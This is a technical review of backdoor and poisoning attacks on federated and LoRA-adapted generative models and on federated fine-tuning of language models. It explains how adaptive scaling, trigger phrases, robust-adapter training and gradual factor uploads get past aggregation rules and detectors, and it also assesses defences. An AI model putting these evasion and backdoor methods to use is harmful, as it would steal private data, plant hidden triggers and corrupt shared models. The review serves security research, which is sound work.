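A backdoor usually has one trigger and one target, but stealing 1,000 pictures takes 1,000 triggers. Gan and colleagues make each trigger by placing patches at two different positions. They allow 225 positions on a 32 by 32 pixel picture, which gives 225 × 224 / 2 = 25,200 different pairs. Using three patches per trigger would give almost 1.9 million combinations.

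For each private picture xᵢ with trigger δᵢ, the attacker's program forms noisy versions as

xₜ = √ᾱₜ xᵢ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) (γε + (1 − γ)δᵢ)

This is the ordinary diffusion formula, except that the trigger is mixed into the noise ε in proportions set by γ. At the last timestep almost nothing of the picture remains, so the network receives noise marked with pattern i and learns to reconstruct picture i from it. To recover the picture, the attacker marks fresh noise with the same pattern and runs the generator. Half of every training batch consists of ordinary pictures, so the client also keeps learning its intended task.

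Averaging limits one client's influence, so the attacker scales up its update. It divides its intended change by its own weight in the average and assumes that the other clients' updates are zero, which is a simpler form of the override that Blanchard and colleagues proved possible. This works best late in training, when honest updates are small, so Gan and colleagues start their attacks from models that have finished most of their training. Their fixed-scaling attack multiplies the update by five, the number of clients.

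Fixed scaling by five is easy to spot because it makes the update five times its natural length, and five is the right factor only if the attacker's weight is exactly one fifth. In the team's own attack, Adaptive Scale Critical Parameters (AdaSCP), the attacker finds a better factor by experiment. The attacker picks a parameter that has almost no effect on the pictures and that training hardly moves, multiplies its change by 50 before uploading, and then checks the next shared model to see how much of that change remains.

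Suppose every client would naturally change this parameter by 1 unit. The attacker sends 50 and the other four send 1 each, so FedAvg returns 54/5 = 10.8. If the server had thrown out the attacker's upload, it would have returned 1. From the returned value f, the attacker calculates

scale = (50 − 1)/(f − 1)

which here gives 49/9.8 = 5. After a rejection f is close to 1 and the formula gives a uselessly large or negative number, so the attacker lowers the scale and tries again. The attack also leaves about 20% of the model's parameters alone, changing only those that matter most for generation.

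### Results on three datasets

The experiments use five clients with different mixes of pictures, and one client is malicious. The attacker tries to steal 1,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, 500 faces from CelebA at 64 by 64 pixels, or 50 bedroom pictures from LSUN Bedroom at 256 by 256. The attack lasts 300 rounds on CIFAR-10 and 150 on each of the other two datasets. In the tables below, FID measures the quality of ordinary output, and MSE compares the triggered output with the private pictures. Multi-metrics is an aggregation rule that evaluates each update using several distance measures.

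Results on CIFAR-10, as FID / MSE:

| Aggregation rule | Data poisoning | Fixed scaling | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the attack | 6.24 / 0.1428 | 6.24 / 0.1428 | 6.24 / 0.1428 |
| FedAvg | 6.87 / 0.1226 | 12.86 / 0.0069 | 12.93 / 0.0117 |
| Krum | 10.09 / 0.1480 | 8.29 / 0.1454 | 30.68 / 0.0861 |
| Multi-Krum | 6.20 / 0.1427 | 6.23 / 0.1426 | 8.23 / 0.1271 |
| FoolsGold | 7.70 / 0.1238 | 459.64 / 0.3124 | 24.21 / 0.0129 |
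| RFA | 6.72 / 0.1241 | 6.12 / 0.1194 | 8.22 / 0.1233 |
| Multi-metrics | 7.09 / 0.1213 | 70.98 / 0.1685 | 15.04 / 0.0328 |

A model never trained on the triggers has an MSE of 0.1428, so values near 0.14 mean that the attack failed. Gan and colleagues consider a backdoor almost useless when its MSE is above 0.1.

Under FedAvg, fixed scaling succeeds in copying the pictures. The MSE falls to 0.0069, about a twentieth of its starting value (a PSNR of 21.6 dB if pixel values run from 0 to 1). FID doubles from 6.24 to 12.86, so the generator still works but its ordinary pictures are worse. When Gan and colleagues split CIFAR-10 evenly among the clients, the same attack reduced image quality less (FID 8.40) and copied the pictures slightly better (MSE 0.0063). The adaptive attack has no advantage under FedAvg, which accepts every client's update. It does better under FoolsGold and Multi-metrics,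 where its errors are low enough for the copied pictures to be recognisable, while fixed scaling only damages the model.

Multi-Krum blocks the theft, at least for 300 rounds. With fixed scaling, the final model scores nearly the same as the starting one on both measures, which suggests that the server kept rejecting the attacker's updates while the honest clients continued training. This run is the closest in the table to one without an attack, and it indicates that further honest training would have left FID close to 6.24. RFA also blocks the theft on CIFAR-10.

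Data poisoning fails in every case in this table, including under FedAvg, so its failure under Multi-Krum or RFA does not show that those rules prevent it. One client that trains on triggered pictures without scaling its update cannot make the shared model memorise 1,000 of them in 300 rounds.

Krum is a poor choice even when it blocks the attack. It keeps only one client's update each round, and one client's images do not represent everyone's, so FID rises to 8.29 even when the attacker steals no images. If Krum picks the attacker's update, that update replaces the average, which probably explains the FID of 30.68 under the adaptive attack. That attack damages the model but still recovers only rough copies.

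The other two datasets give a less tidy picture:

| Aggregation rule | CelebA, data poisoning | CelebA, fixed scaling | CelebA, adaptive | LSUN, data poisoning | LSUN, fixed scaling | LSUN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before the attack | 6.00 / 0.1507 | 6.00 / 0.1507 | 6.00 / 0.1507 | 9.84 / 0.2594 | 9.84 / 0.2594 | 9.84 / 0.2594 |
| FedAvg | 5.91 / 0.1304 | 16.05 / 0.0465 | 7.00 / 0.0082 | 23.50 / 0.0969 | 33.20 / 0.0723 | 22.30 / 0.0544 |
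| Krum | 7.64 / 0.1520 | 7.95 / 0.1524 | 13.66 / 0.0367 | 12.28 / 0.2512 | 11.97 / 0.2557 | 51.15 / 0.1634 |
| Multi-Krum | 6.13 / 0.1506 | 6.16 / 0.1504 | 4.55 / 0.1312 | 25.31 / 0.1169 | 13.31 / 0.2539 | 25.81 / 0.1131 |
| FoolsGold | 6.22 / 0.1441 | 446.81 / 0.3161 | 7.36 / 0.0103 | 23.47 / 0.1321 | 404.92 / 0.2529 | 28.50 / 0.0554 |
| RFA | 5.74 / 0.1212 | 5.49 / 0.0858 | 6.20 / 0.1029 | 23.45 / 0.0947 | 21.80 / 0.0894 | 24.36 / 0.1162 |
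| Multi-metrics | 6.65 / 0.0922 | No result | 7.62 / 0.0104 | 22.44 / 0.0862 | 174.83 / 0.3135 | 22.28 / 0.0623 |

On CelebA, the adaptive attack copies 500 faces under FedAvg while raising FID by only one point, and it does almost as well under FoolsGold and Multi-metrics. Fixed scaling, which multiplies by five, does much worse, perhaps because five is too large a factor for this dataset. The attacker's client holds 56,324 of the 202,599 faces, a weight of 27.8%, so the correct factor is 3.60 and five is 39% too high. On CIFAR-10, that client holds 11,020 of 50,000 pictures, so the correct factor is 4.54 and five is only 10% too high.

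The bedroom results are harder to interpret. Multi-Krum rejects the scaled updates here too, since the MSE stays near its starting value, but FID still rises from 9.84 to 13.31. Some of the quality loss in the LSUN columns must come from the extra training or from Multi-Krum itself, not the attack. Multi-Krum also lets part of the unscaled data poisoning through, with an MSE of 0.1169. Unscaled updates are harder to distinguish by distance, and the model has only 50 pictures to memorise rather than 1,000. No attack brings the MSE below 0.05 on LSUN, so these copies are much rougher than those of the faces.

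Gan and colleagues repeated the adaptive attack with two more random splits of CIFAR-10 and CelebA. On CIFAR-10, the MSE averaged 0.0118 (standard deviation 0.0004) under FedAvg and 0.1284 (standard deviation 0.0012) under Multi-Krum, so the difference between the two rules does not depend on one particular split. FID under Krum varied much more, averaging 20.31 with a standard deviation of 7.69. With ten clients instead of five, the theft still largely succeeded under FedAvg, with an MSE of 0.0177.

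### Why fixed scaling destroyed the model

Under FoolsGold, fixed scaling raises FID above 400 on all three datasets. The generator no longer produces usable pictures, and the triggers retrieve nothing. The attack therefore fails to steal data, but it would succeed for an attacker who only wanted to ruin the shared model.

Gan and colleagues blame the large fixed factor, because diffusion training is sensitive to oversized updates. They don't explain why FoolsGold in particular should make this worse. One possible reason is that FoolsGold tends to penalise honest clients that resemble one another and spare a lone attacker. Under FedAvg, an attacker's weight of one fifth cancels out a factor of five. If FoolsGold raises that weight towards 1, the shared model takes a step up to five times too large in every round.

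The team's tests of AdaSCP's separate parts fit this explanation. When the attacker kept the fixed factor and changed fewer parameters, FID under FoolsGold stayed at 461.81. When the attacker used the estimated factor instead, FID fell to 38.22 and the MSE to 0.0273. The size of the factor made the difference, although nobody has measured the weights FoolsGold assigned during the collapse.

### Longer attacks and fading backdoors

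Multi-Krum stopped the adaptive attack on CIFAR-10 for 300 rounds but not for 1,500. When Gan and colleagues extended the attack, the MSE fell from 0.1271 to 0.0088, and FID was only 8.55. The attacker's updates were at first about 6.7 times as far away as the honest ones, but it lowered their scale after each rejection until they were close enough for Multi-Krum to include them in its average. Surviving a few hundred rounds is therefore weak evidence that a defence will protect a federation that trains for thousands.

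Backdoors also fade once the attacker leaves. Gan and colleagues took a model poisoned under FedAvg and continued training it with honest clients only. After about 100 rounds, the MSE had risen above 0.1 and the quality of ordinary pictures had improved. They suggest ending every training run with such a clean period. However, this requires the server to know which clients are honest, and a server that knew this would have little need for the clean period. The backdoor also doesn't fade if the attacker stays until the last round.

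A simpler precaution is to keep the model on the server and release only the generated images. The triggers in this attack are in the starting noise, so an outsider who cannot supply the noise cannot use them. However, the participants then don't receive the shared model, which is often their reason for joining the federation.

Norm clipping might also stop AdaSCP, because it would shrink the enlarged parameter that carries information back to the attacker. Gan and colleagues excluded clipping and the addition of noise from their comparison because, they argue, both harm diffusion training. Their evidence is one model trained from scratch with clipping, which had a much worse FID (80.82 instead of 6.24). This leaves open whether a looser limit would work, or whether clipping would do as much harm when clients only fine-tune a pretrained model.

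### What LoRA would change

*DataStealing* covers federated training and diffusion models but not LoRA or text prompts. A small LoRA adapter has less room for stolen pictures than a full model. The 1,000 CIFAR-10 targets are about 3.07 MB uncompressed, roughly the size of the adapter in the Flower example, which also has to learn to generate flowers. This comparison is crude, because an adapter could store each picture in far fewer numbers if the base model can already generate cats and lorries. Still, it suggests that an attacker would have to steal fewer pictures, and the paper's tests found that the theft became easier as the number of targets fell.

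Scaling would also be harder to control, because enlarging both A and B enlarges the mixed terms in the average. However, a text-to-image model gives the attacker a more convenient place for triggers, the prompt. If a secret phrase in the prompt retrieves a picture, keeping the model on a server offers no protection, because ordinary users can type prompts.

### Swapped labels in federated GANs

A malicious client can also corrupt a generator with far less effort by mislabelling its own training pictures. The experiments on this attack use generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator learns to make pictures that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. A conditional GAN gives both networks a class label, so a user can ask for a cat or a dog.

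Shah and Ghosh (2026), in *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, had malicious clients label every cat in CIFAR-10 as a dog and, in the handwriting datasets FEMNIST and MNIST, label the digit 3 as a 2 and an 8 respectively. Each of the 50 clients trained the full model, and the server used plain FedAvg.

The effect depends on five quantities. A fraction α of the clients is malicious, and each relabels a share p of its source-class pictures (the cats) as the target class (the dogs). The attackers can also count each relabelled picture r times during training, which the study calls oversampling. With Πₛ and Πₜ for the share of all pictures in the source and target classes,

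Δ = α p r Πₛ and β = Δ/(Πₜ + Δ)

Here β is the share of cat pictures among those the generator learns to associate with the label "dog". It learns the mixture (1 − β)Pₜ + βPₛ, where Pₜ is the distribution of pictures of real dogs and Pₛ is the distribution of pictures of real cats.

If both classes are equally common and 5 of the 50 clients relabel all their cats, β is 0.1/1.1, or 9%. If those clients also count each cat five times, β becomes 0.5/1.5, or 33%. The 33% is somewhat too high because each client divides its loss by the total weight of its pictures. Counting cats five times therefore reduces the influence of the client's other pictures without increasing the client's share of the average. With ten equally common classes, accounting for this gives about 27%.

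The table shows how five malicious clients with fivefold oversampling changed FID:

| Dataset | Relabelling | Overall FID, clean | Overall FID, attacked | Target-class FID, clean | Target-class FID, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 3 as 2 | 28.4 | 28.6 | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| MNIST | 3 as 8 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 10.3 | 18.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cat as dog | 52.6 | 52.9 | 58.4 | 84.1 |

The attack barely changes overall FID because most classes are unaffected and the full set of images still contains many realistic cats and dogs. Even with all 50 clients malicious, overall FID on CIFAR-10 rises only from 52.6 to 56.0, while FID for dogs reaches 149.2, so a server that monitors only overall quality would miss the attack.

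Shah and Ghosh also argue from theory that the attack is hard to detect in the target class itself. They measure differences between distributions with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, and with a related quantity χ². Writing P̃ₜ for the poisoned dogs, they find for small β

KL(Pₛ ‖ P̃ₜ) ≈ KL(Pₛ ‖ Pₜ) − βχ²

KL(Pₜ ‖ P̃ₜ) ≈ ½β²χ²

where χ² compares cats with dogs. The first line says that the poisoned dogs become more like cats in proportion to β. The second says that they drift away from real dogs only in proportion to β², so a small dose should do damage while leaving little sign of it.

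The measurements do not support this at small doses. On FEMNIST, with five malicious clients and no oversampling, the first divergence stayed about the same (220.99 before, 222.87 after), showing no measurable damage. The second jumped from 0.38 to 39.87, then fell to 22.97 with ten malicious clients. The theory predicts roughly the reverse. Part of the jump may come from comparing generators from separate training runs, which differ even without an attack. Either way, the FID table is much better evidence than the KL results that such an attack can go unnoticed.

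Shah and Ghosh did not test a defence. They expect checks on individual classes to be difficult, because a defender would have to examine every pair of source and target classes. But the FID for a single class reveals the problem even if the defender does not know where the wrong pictures came from, so CIFAR-10 needs only ten scores. The harder requirement is a set of real pictures for each class, which a federated server often lacks. A text-to-image generator also has no fixed list of classes, so its server would have to guess which prompts to test.

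### An earlier attack on medical GANs

The first work on poisoning federated GANs concerned medical images. In *Backdoor Attack is A Devil in Federated GAN-based Medical Image Synthesis*, a paper from 2022, Jin and Li showed that a patch covering less than 0.5% of each training image could corrupt the shared model. Jin and Li's longer study, *Backdoor Attack and Defense in Federated Generative Adversarial Network-based Medical Image Synthesis* (2022), used four clients, one of them malicious, and trained on either skin photographs or chest X-rays. The malicious client pasted the same patch into the bottom right corner of all its images and otherwise trained as instructed.

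This is sabotage rather than a backdoor in the usual sense, despite the titles, because the damage appears without a trigger. The clients share their generators but keep their discriminators local. Every real picture on the malicious client has the patch, so the discriminator learns to detect the patch and ignore the rest of the picture. It then classifies every generated picture as fake and gives the generator no useful feedback. The generator deteriorates, and averaging spreads the damage to the other clients.

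A 32 by 32 patch on a 256 by 256 skin photograph raised the LPIPS distance for benign lesions from 0.6735 to 1.0373. Larger patches did not always do more harm, probably because the patch affects the shared generator only indirectly. The 32 by 32 patch was the most damaging for skin photographs and the 64 by 64 patch for X-rays.

The poisoning also harmed diagnostic classifiers trained on the generated pictures. Jin and Li trained these classifiers on real pictures plus 1,000 synthetic ones per class. For skin lesions, with one real picture per class, synthetic pictures from a clean federation raised accuracy from 0.50, which is chance level, to 0.73. Once the classifier had more than 200 real pictures per class, adding pictures from the poisoned generator gave worse results than using no synthetic pictures.

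Their defence, FedDetect, uses the generator's training loss, which each client reports along with its update. The malicious client's loss tends to be unusually high. After ten rounds the server starts searching for outliers with an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the values at random and flags those that are isolated after few splits. Each time the server flags a client, it multiplies that client's weight by dᶜ, where c is the number of flags so far and d is 0.9 for skin photographs and 0.8 for X-rays. With d = 0.9, ten flags reduce a client's weight to 0.9⁵⁵, about 0.3% of an unflagged client's.

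Averaged over patch sizes and classes, the defences gave these LPIPS distances, where lower is better:

| Defence | Skin photographs | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| FedDetect | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Retraining on clean pictures | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Flipping or rotating training pictures | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Sign-based robust aggregation | 1.00 | 0.79 |

FedDetect brought both scores close to those of an unattacked federation. The robust aggregation method in the last row, which reverses the update wherever too few clients agree on its sign, left the skin photographs nearly as bad as with no defence. Jin and Li did not test Krum, the median or the other distance-based rules.

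FedDetect works only if clients report their losses truthfully. Jin and Li assume trusted hardware that forces even the malicious client to run the correct program, so the attacker can change only its pictures. The attacker in *DataStealing* can rewrite the program and could report any loss. Diffusion models also have no discriminator to fool, so even a truthfully reported loss may not reveal a client that learns extra pictures on secret triggers. Jin and Li leave diffusion models to future work.

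### Quality loss without an attacker

Poor pictures alone do not show that a client is malicious. *FedPhD* (2025) trained diffusion models on CIFAR-10 with 20 honest clients, a fifth of them active in each round. FedAvg gave a higher (worse) FID than training on pooled data even when every client had a similar mix of pictures, and a much higher one when the mixes differed.

The federated GAN in *Parameter-Efficient and Personalized Federated Training of Generative Models at the Edge* had the same difficulty. Most clients held only one or two kinds of picture, and plain FedAvg reached an FID of 52.9, compared with 25.8 for a full model trained on pooled data. FID therefore doubled with no attacker present, and the proportional loss of quality was about the same as from stealing 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Low-rank adapters narrowed the gap, with an FID of 35.4 with federated training and 28.1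 on pooled data.

Monitoring FID on the server each round would immediately reveal the collapse under FoolsGold, but probably not the CelebA theft, in which 500 private faces entered the model and FID rose from 6.00 to 7.00.

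## Experiments with poisoned LoRA adapters

The federated experiments so far attacked generators that clients trained in full, but other researchers have poisoned LoRA adapters. Some of the experiments closest to a federated image generator show what a malicious adapter can make an image generator draw when one party trains it alone. The rest use language models that clients train together, and show how a malicious client can get a harmful adapter past a server.

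### A trigger phrase hidden in one adapter

*When LoRA Betrays* introduces MasqLoRA, a method for hiding a backdoor in an adapter that otherwise works normally. In the main test, the adapter teaches Stable Diffusion to draw cars. If the prompt contains "a cool car" instead of "a car", the generator draws a cat, a dog or a plane, whichever the attacker chose. Poisoned examples make up 30% of the training set, and the adapter changes both the text encoder and the U-Net.

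After ordinary LoRA training on the same kind of poisoned data, the trigger produced the target in only 5.4% of images on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 4.9% on SDXL. According to the paper, this is because "car" and "cool car" have similar text vectors, but the attacker wants very different pictures for them. A low-rank update tends to change the response to similar vectors in similar ways, so the clean and poisoned examples conflict during training.

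MasqLoRA gets around this by changing what the trigger means to the model. An extra training term moves the trigger's text vector towards the target's:

T′(trigger) ≈ T(target)

where T is the original text encoder and T′ is the encoder with the adapter. The base model can already draw a cat, so the adapter only has to redirect the phrase.

With this change, success rose to 99.8% on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 99.6% on SDXL, averaged over the three targets. Each target had 5,000 triggered images, which the model Gemini 2.5 Pro classified. Ordinary car pictures changed little:

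| Adapter (Stable Diffusion v1.5) | Attack success | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | – | – | 32.36 |
| Ordinary training on poisoned data | 5.4% | 15.54 | 0.117 | 32.26 |
| MasqLoRA | 99.8% | 15.97 | 0.118 | 31.42 |

FID and LPIPS here measure the distance from a clean adapter's output. The working and failed backdoors score nearly the same on both, so neither measure would help a server tell them apart. The CLIP score falls by about one point. *LoRango* (2026), which studies attacks that use pairs of adapters, reports a lower success rate of 90.3% for MasqLoRA on SDXL, so the near-perfect figure may depend on the test.

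MasqLoRA also works in adapters that teach an artistic style. Adding "high-quality" to the prompt produced nudity, gore or other prohibited content in 75% to 88% of images, depending on the style and the type of content. People often put such words in prompts, so a user could set off this backdoor by accident.

The MasqLoRA experiments did not test any existing defence. The paper proposes detecting a backdoor by measuring the similarity between "car" and "cool car" in the model before and after loading the adapter. A clean adapter changed the similarity slightly, while the backdoored one made it collapse. However, the demonstration used the known trigger, and a server that didn't know the trigger would have to guess which phrases to compare.

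### Poisoned copies of popular adapters

In *Customization under Fire*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied adapters that users share on the websites Civitai and Liblib. Their method, PoisonLoRA, has two forms. Concept hijacking links an ordinary word to an advertisement, so that "sportswear" adds a Nike logo or "sexy" adds the address of a phishing site. Task injection hides a password that unlocks sexual or bloody images.

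The team poisoned copies of seven popular adapters, using DreamShaper, a community version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, as the base model. For concept hijacking, the attacker generates fewer than 20 clean pictures with the original adapter and makes altered copies that contain the logo or address. The attacker then trains a new adapter to imitate the original on clean prompts and to reproduce the altered pictures when the prompt contains the chosen word. Task injection edits the key and value matrices in the cross-attention layers so that the password has the same effect as a forbidden word. The edit takes about 17 seconds and needs no pictures.

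Users often rescale adapters or load them on other base models, so PoisonLoRA trains the backdoor to survive small changes in the weights:

minimise over Δ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(W₀ + α(Δ + δ))

Here Δ is the adapter, δ is a small disturbance, ρ limits the size of δ, and the loss L combines the attack with normal use. At each training step, the program estimates the most damaging δ and improves the adapter under that disturbance.

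Chen and colleagues tested each attack on five adapters, with 500 images per setting:

| Attack | Success with PoisonLoRA |
|---|---|
| Phishing address | 86.4–97.8% |
| Nike logo | 91.2–96.4% |
| Sexual images | 84.8–99.2% |
| Bloody images | 90.0–100% |

As in the MasqLoRA experiments, ordinary poisoned training failed. With 50 training pictures, 10 of them poisoned, it succeeded about 1% of the time for sexual images and never for phishing or bloody images. Earlier attack methods succeeded at most 7.4% of the time for the Nike logo. This is no better than chance, because DreamShaper draws the logo in 13.8% of "sportswear" pictures without an adapter and in 4.4% to 11% with a clean one.

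Without the trigger, the hidden behaviour appeared in at most 4% of images from neutral prompts and 6% when the prompt included the adapter's own style word. FID between clean and poisoned output ranged from 90 to 214, but a clean adapter scored 186 against itself with different random seeds, so a high score does not necessarily indicate poisoning. In blind comparisons, people preferred the poisoned adapter's picture 40% to 60% of the time, depending on the adapter.

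Both websites accepted the team's private test uploads. The best versions of PEFTGuard, a detector that looks for poisoning in the adapter weights, caught all 50 poisoned adapters in a test but also flagged 16 of 50 clean ones, and 22 of 50 when the poisoned adapters had a target that was not in the training data. Chen and colleagues also ran an automated search for triggers. After more than 24 hours on one GPU, it had not found the real trigger words, although one odd prompt made the phishing adapter draw fragments of text.

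### Merging is not the same as averaging

Users of these websites often merge several adapters into one, which looks like a round of federated averaging. Chen and colleagues merged a poisoned oil-painting adapter with a clean character adapter and used prompts that contained the trigger and both adapters' style words:

| Poisoned : clean | Phishing success | Sexual-image success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 0.66 | 98.6% | 88.4% |
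| 1 : 1 | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| 1 : 1.5 | 72.8% | 50.2% |

At a ratio of 1:1.5, the phishing trigger alone worked 29.4% of the time. Adding the poisoned adapter's style word raised the success rate to 75.2%, while adding only the clean adapter's word lowered it to 21.8%. In another test, the team merged a poisoned adapter with five clean ones in succession, and the phishing and logo attacks still succeeded in every image.

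These results suggest that honest clients could not dilute a backdoor, but the same study's tests of adapter strength point the other way. The table shows what happened to poisoned copies of a line-drawing adapter when users turned them down:

| Adapter strength | Phishing | Nike logo | Sexual images | Bloody images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 54% | 2% | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0% | 80% | 48% | 56% |
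| 0.9 | 64% | 92% | 80% | 96% |
| 1.0 | 98% | 94% | 90% | 100% |

The oil-painting adapter from the merging test also had 0% phishing success at half strength. If a 1:1 merge had averaged the two adapters, the poisoned one would have been at half strength and the attack should have failed, but it succeeded 97% of the time. The merges therefore almost certainly kept the poisoned adapter at full strength and added the clean one to it.

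With ten equal clients, FedAvg reduces a poisoned adapter to 10% of its strength if the server averages the products of the LoRA factors, and to 1% if it averages the factors separately. The strength table is therefore a better guide to FedAvg than the merging table, and it implies that one poisoned upload of normal size would have little effect. The attacker can compensate by enlarging the adapter before uploading it, as Chen and colleagues also suggest, but that makes the upload easier to detect.

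MasqLoRA's merging test provides even less evidence about dilution by honest adapters, because all four adapters it combined contained backdoors. Merging them reduced the success rate of the object backdoor from 99.8% to 91.6% and that of the style backdoor from 81.4% to 65.5%.

*LoRango* splits the attack between two adapters that are almost harmless until someone loads them together. One adds a faint code to the generator's internal features. The other contains two branches that cancel each other out unless the code is present. With both adapters loaded, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and 98.7% on SDXL, compared with 2.8% to 4.6% with either adapter alone. It still worked 87% to 99% of the time with four unrelated adapters added.

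A server that tested each client's adapter by generating pictures would probably accept both halves of the attack. But the attack needs two cooperating clients, and the experiments loaded both adapters at fixed strengths. Federated averaging would weaken both the code and the response to it, and nobody has tested whether the attack would still work.

### Normal-looking factors in federated language models

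The little evidence on federated adapters comes from language models. *FedGraph* (2026), an October paper on defences, still describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

The Gradient Assembly Poisoning (GAP) attack by Dong and colleagues targets servers that check and average the two LoRA factors separately. They write the product of the factors as AB, so this report swaps their A and B. Each attacker controls one client, knows how the system works and sees the shared adapter that the server broadcasts, but cannot see other clients' data and does not coordinate with other attackers.

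The attacker first trains a malicious adapter offline, with factors B* and A*. In each federated round, it then chooses an upload that brings the next average as close as possible to this target without moving too far. For either factor F, with target F*, this means

minimise ‖E[F̄] − F*‖, subject to ‖F − F_prev‖ ≤ δ and ‖F − μ‖ ≤ γ

Here E[F̄] is the expected average after the attacker's upload, F_prev is the attacker's previous upload and μ is the clients' mean. The limits δ and γ keep the upload's movement and its distance from the mean within the range of honest clients. The formulas for these limits use the largest values among individual clients, which the attacker cannot learn from the broadcast average. The attacker would have to estimate those values, and a poor estimate would make the attack slower or easier to detect.

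Dong and colleagues tested GAP on GPT-2, ChatGLM-6B and three sizes of LLaMA. Ten clients, two of them malicious, fine-tuned each model on instructions from a public set of 15,000. All clients took part in every round, and the server used FedAvg. BLEU measures word overlap with a reference answer, and higher scores are better. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a language model, so a high value suggests unnatural writing.

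| Model | BLEU, clean → attacked | Perplexity, clean → attacked | Answers with malicious content, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 0.80 → 0.71 | 14.9 → 30.4 | 1.43% → 6.55% |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.77 → 0.83 | 21.6 → 33.7 | 0.39% → 3.66% |
| LLaMA-33B | 0.81 → 0.81 | 18.0 → 38.0 | 3.13% → 5.13% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 0.76 → 0.57 | 21.3 → 70.1 | 0.32% → 5.60% |
| GPT-2 | 0.69 → 0.66 | 5.9 → 5.2 | 0% → 0.67% |

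The overall rate of malicious answers rose in all five models but stayed below 7%. The paper's most striking figure, an 833% increase, is a rise from 0.81% to 7.56% on geography and engineering questions in LLaMA-7B. The headline BLEU result for LLaMA-13B is less reliable, because the introduction reports a fall from 0.83 to 0.71 while the results table shows a rise from 0.77 to 0.83. Perplexity is stronger evidence of damage, as it roughly doubled in two of the LLaMA models and more than tripled in ChatGLM.

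Three detectors missed the attackers almost completely:

| Detector | Malicious clients detected | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Norm threshold | 0% | 0% |
| FoolsGold | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Spectral Signatures | 0% | 13.65% |

The norm threshold flags uploads that lie far from the mean, and the attack avoids producing such uploads. Spectral Signatures looks for unusual directions in the data, and it flagged many honest clients and no malicious ones. Dong and colleagues did not test Krum, the median or a check on the product BA.

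The paper attributes GAP's success to defences checking the LoRA factors separately instead of checking their product, and the algebra of low-rank updates confirms that the two checks can give different results. But the attack gives each factor its own target and approaches it in small steps, so the product may also change slowly. That slow change could explain the missed detections equally well, and if it does, checking products would not be enough. The experiments cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

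### Updates that imitate honest clients

*Graph Representation Learning Augmented Model Manipulation on Federated Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes a more powerful attacker who can see some honest clients' individual updates. Its method, AugMP, treats the adapter's parameters as points in a graph and links those that vary together across honest clients. A neural network learns this pattern and helps generate a malicious update that follows it. The attacker then adjusts the update to increase the shared model's error while keeping the update's distance and cosine similarity within set limits.

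The tests ran for 50 rounds with five honest and two malicious clients, who trained three small language models to sort texts by topic. On news articles, accuracy fell by about 10% for DistilBERT, 26% for Pythia and 5.8% for Qwen2.5. On questions from Yahoo! Answers, it fell by about 8%, 13% and 11%, in the same order. Two simpler attacks did less damage.

The accuracy results are good evidence that two clients in seven can damage a shared adapter, but the evidence that they can do so undetected is weaker. Cai and colleagues' plots show similar distances and cosine similarities for malicious and honest updates, but they did not run a robust aggregation rule. The attack also assumes that the attacker can see other clients' updates, which is a strong assumption except in a system such as FLoRA that sends them to every client.

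Cai and colleagues define an update as the product BA, so their attack does not depend on the server checking the factors B and A separately. If the attack evades detection as well as the plots suggest, checking the product instead would not stop it.

### What carries over to a federated image generator

An adapter's low rank limits some attacks much more than others. MasqLoRA succeeds at rank 8 in the text encoder and rank 16 in the U-Net because it redirects a phrase to something the base model can already draw. The phishing attack has to add a specific web address, and its success rose from near zero at rank 4 to over 95% at rank 32. The Flower example appears to use rank 4, so it may have too little capacity for that attack. *DataStealing* had to store whole private pictures, which needs even more capacity.

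The language-model experiments give no simple rule about rank. *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026) reports that a malicious server had more trouble planting a backdoor at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with full fine-tuning. In Cai and colleagues' tests, training more parameters made the attack more damaging on DistilBERT but less damaging on Qwen2.5. Liang and colleagues found that ordinary LoRA training could plant text backdoors more than 80% of the time. Ordinary poisoning therefore failed in MasqLoRA's tests partly because the trigger was similar to a normal prompt, and its failure does not show that LoRA resists backdoors in general.

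Honest clients should dilute a single poisoned upload enough to stop most of these attacks, but federated training repeats the averaging many times. Suppose an attacker with weight p uploads the complete backdoor in every round, and honest training removes a fraction f of whatever backdoor the clients receive. If the server averages products, the backdoor's strength s changes from one round to the next as

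s_next = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)s

With p = 0.1 and honest training removing none of the backdoor (f = 0), the backdoor's strength passes 0.5 after 7 rounds and reaches 0.9 after 22. If honest training removes 10% of the backdoor per round, the strength never rises above 0.53, which is too low for the phishing attack. If it removes 1%, the strength approaches 0.92 and the attack would probably work.

The outcome therefore depends on how quickly honest clients erase the backdoor, which nobody has measured for image adapters. Clients whose captions never contain the trigger have no examples that directly correct the backdoor, which favours the attacker. A trigger such as "cool car" is more vulnerable to erasure, because clients with ordinary car pictures keep training on a similar phrase. *DataStealing* found that a backdoor in a fully trained generator took about 100 rounds of honest training to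 fade, so erasure may be slow.

The calculation also assumes that the server accepts the complete backdoor in every round. GAP avoids such conspicuous uploads by making gradual changes, and it still reached its target in 42 rounds on LLaMA-13B, where data poisoning took 82, and in 33 on ChatGLM, where data poisoning took 75. Its method should carry over to image generators, because the algebra of B and A is the same in any linear layer. The amount of damage may differ, since a small error in an image generator passes through dozens of denoising steps, which could amplify or correct it.

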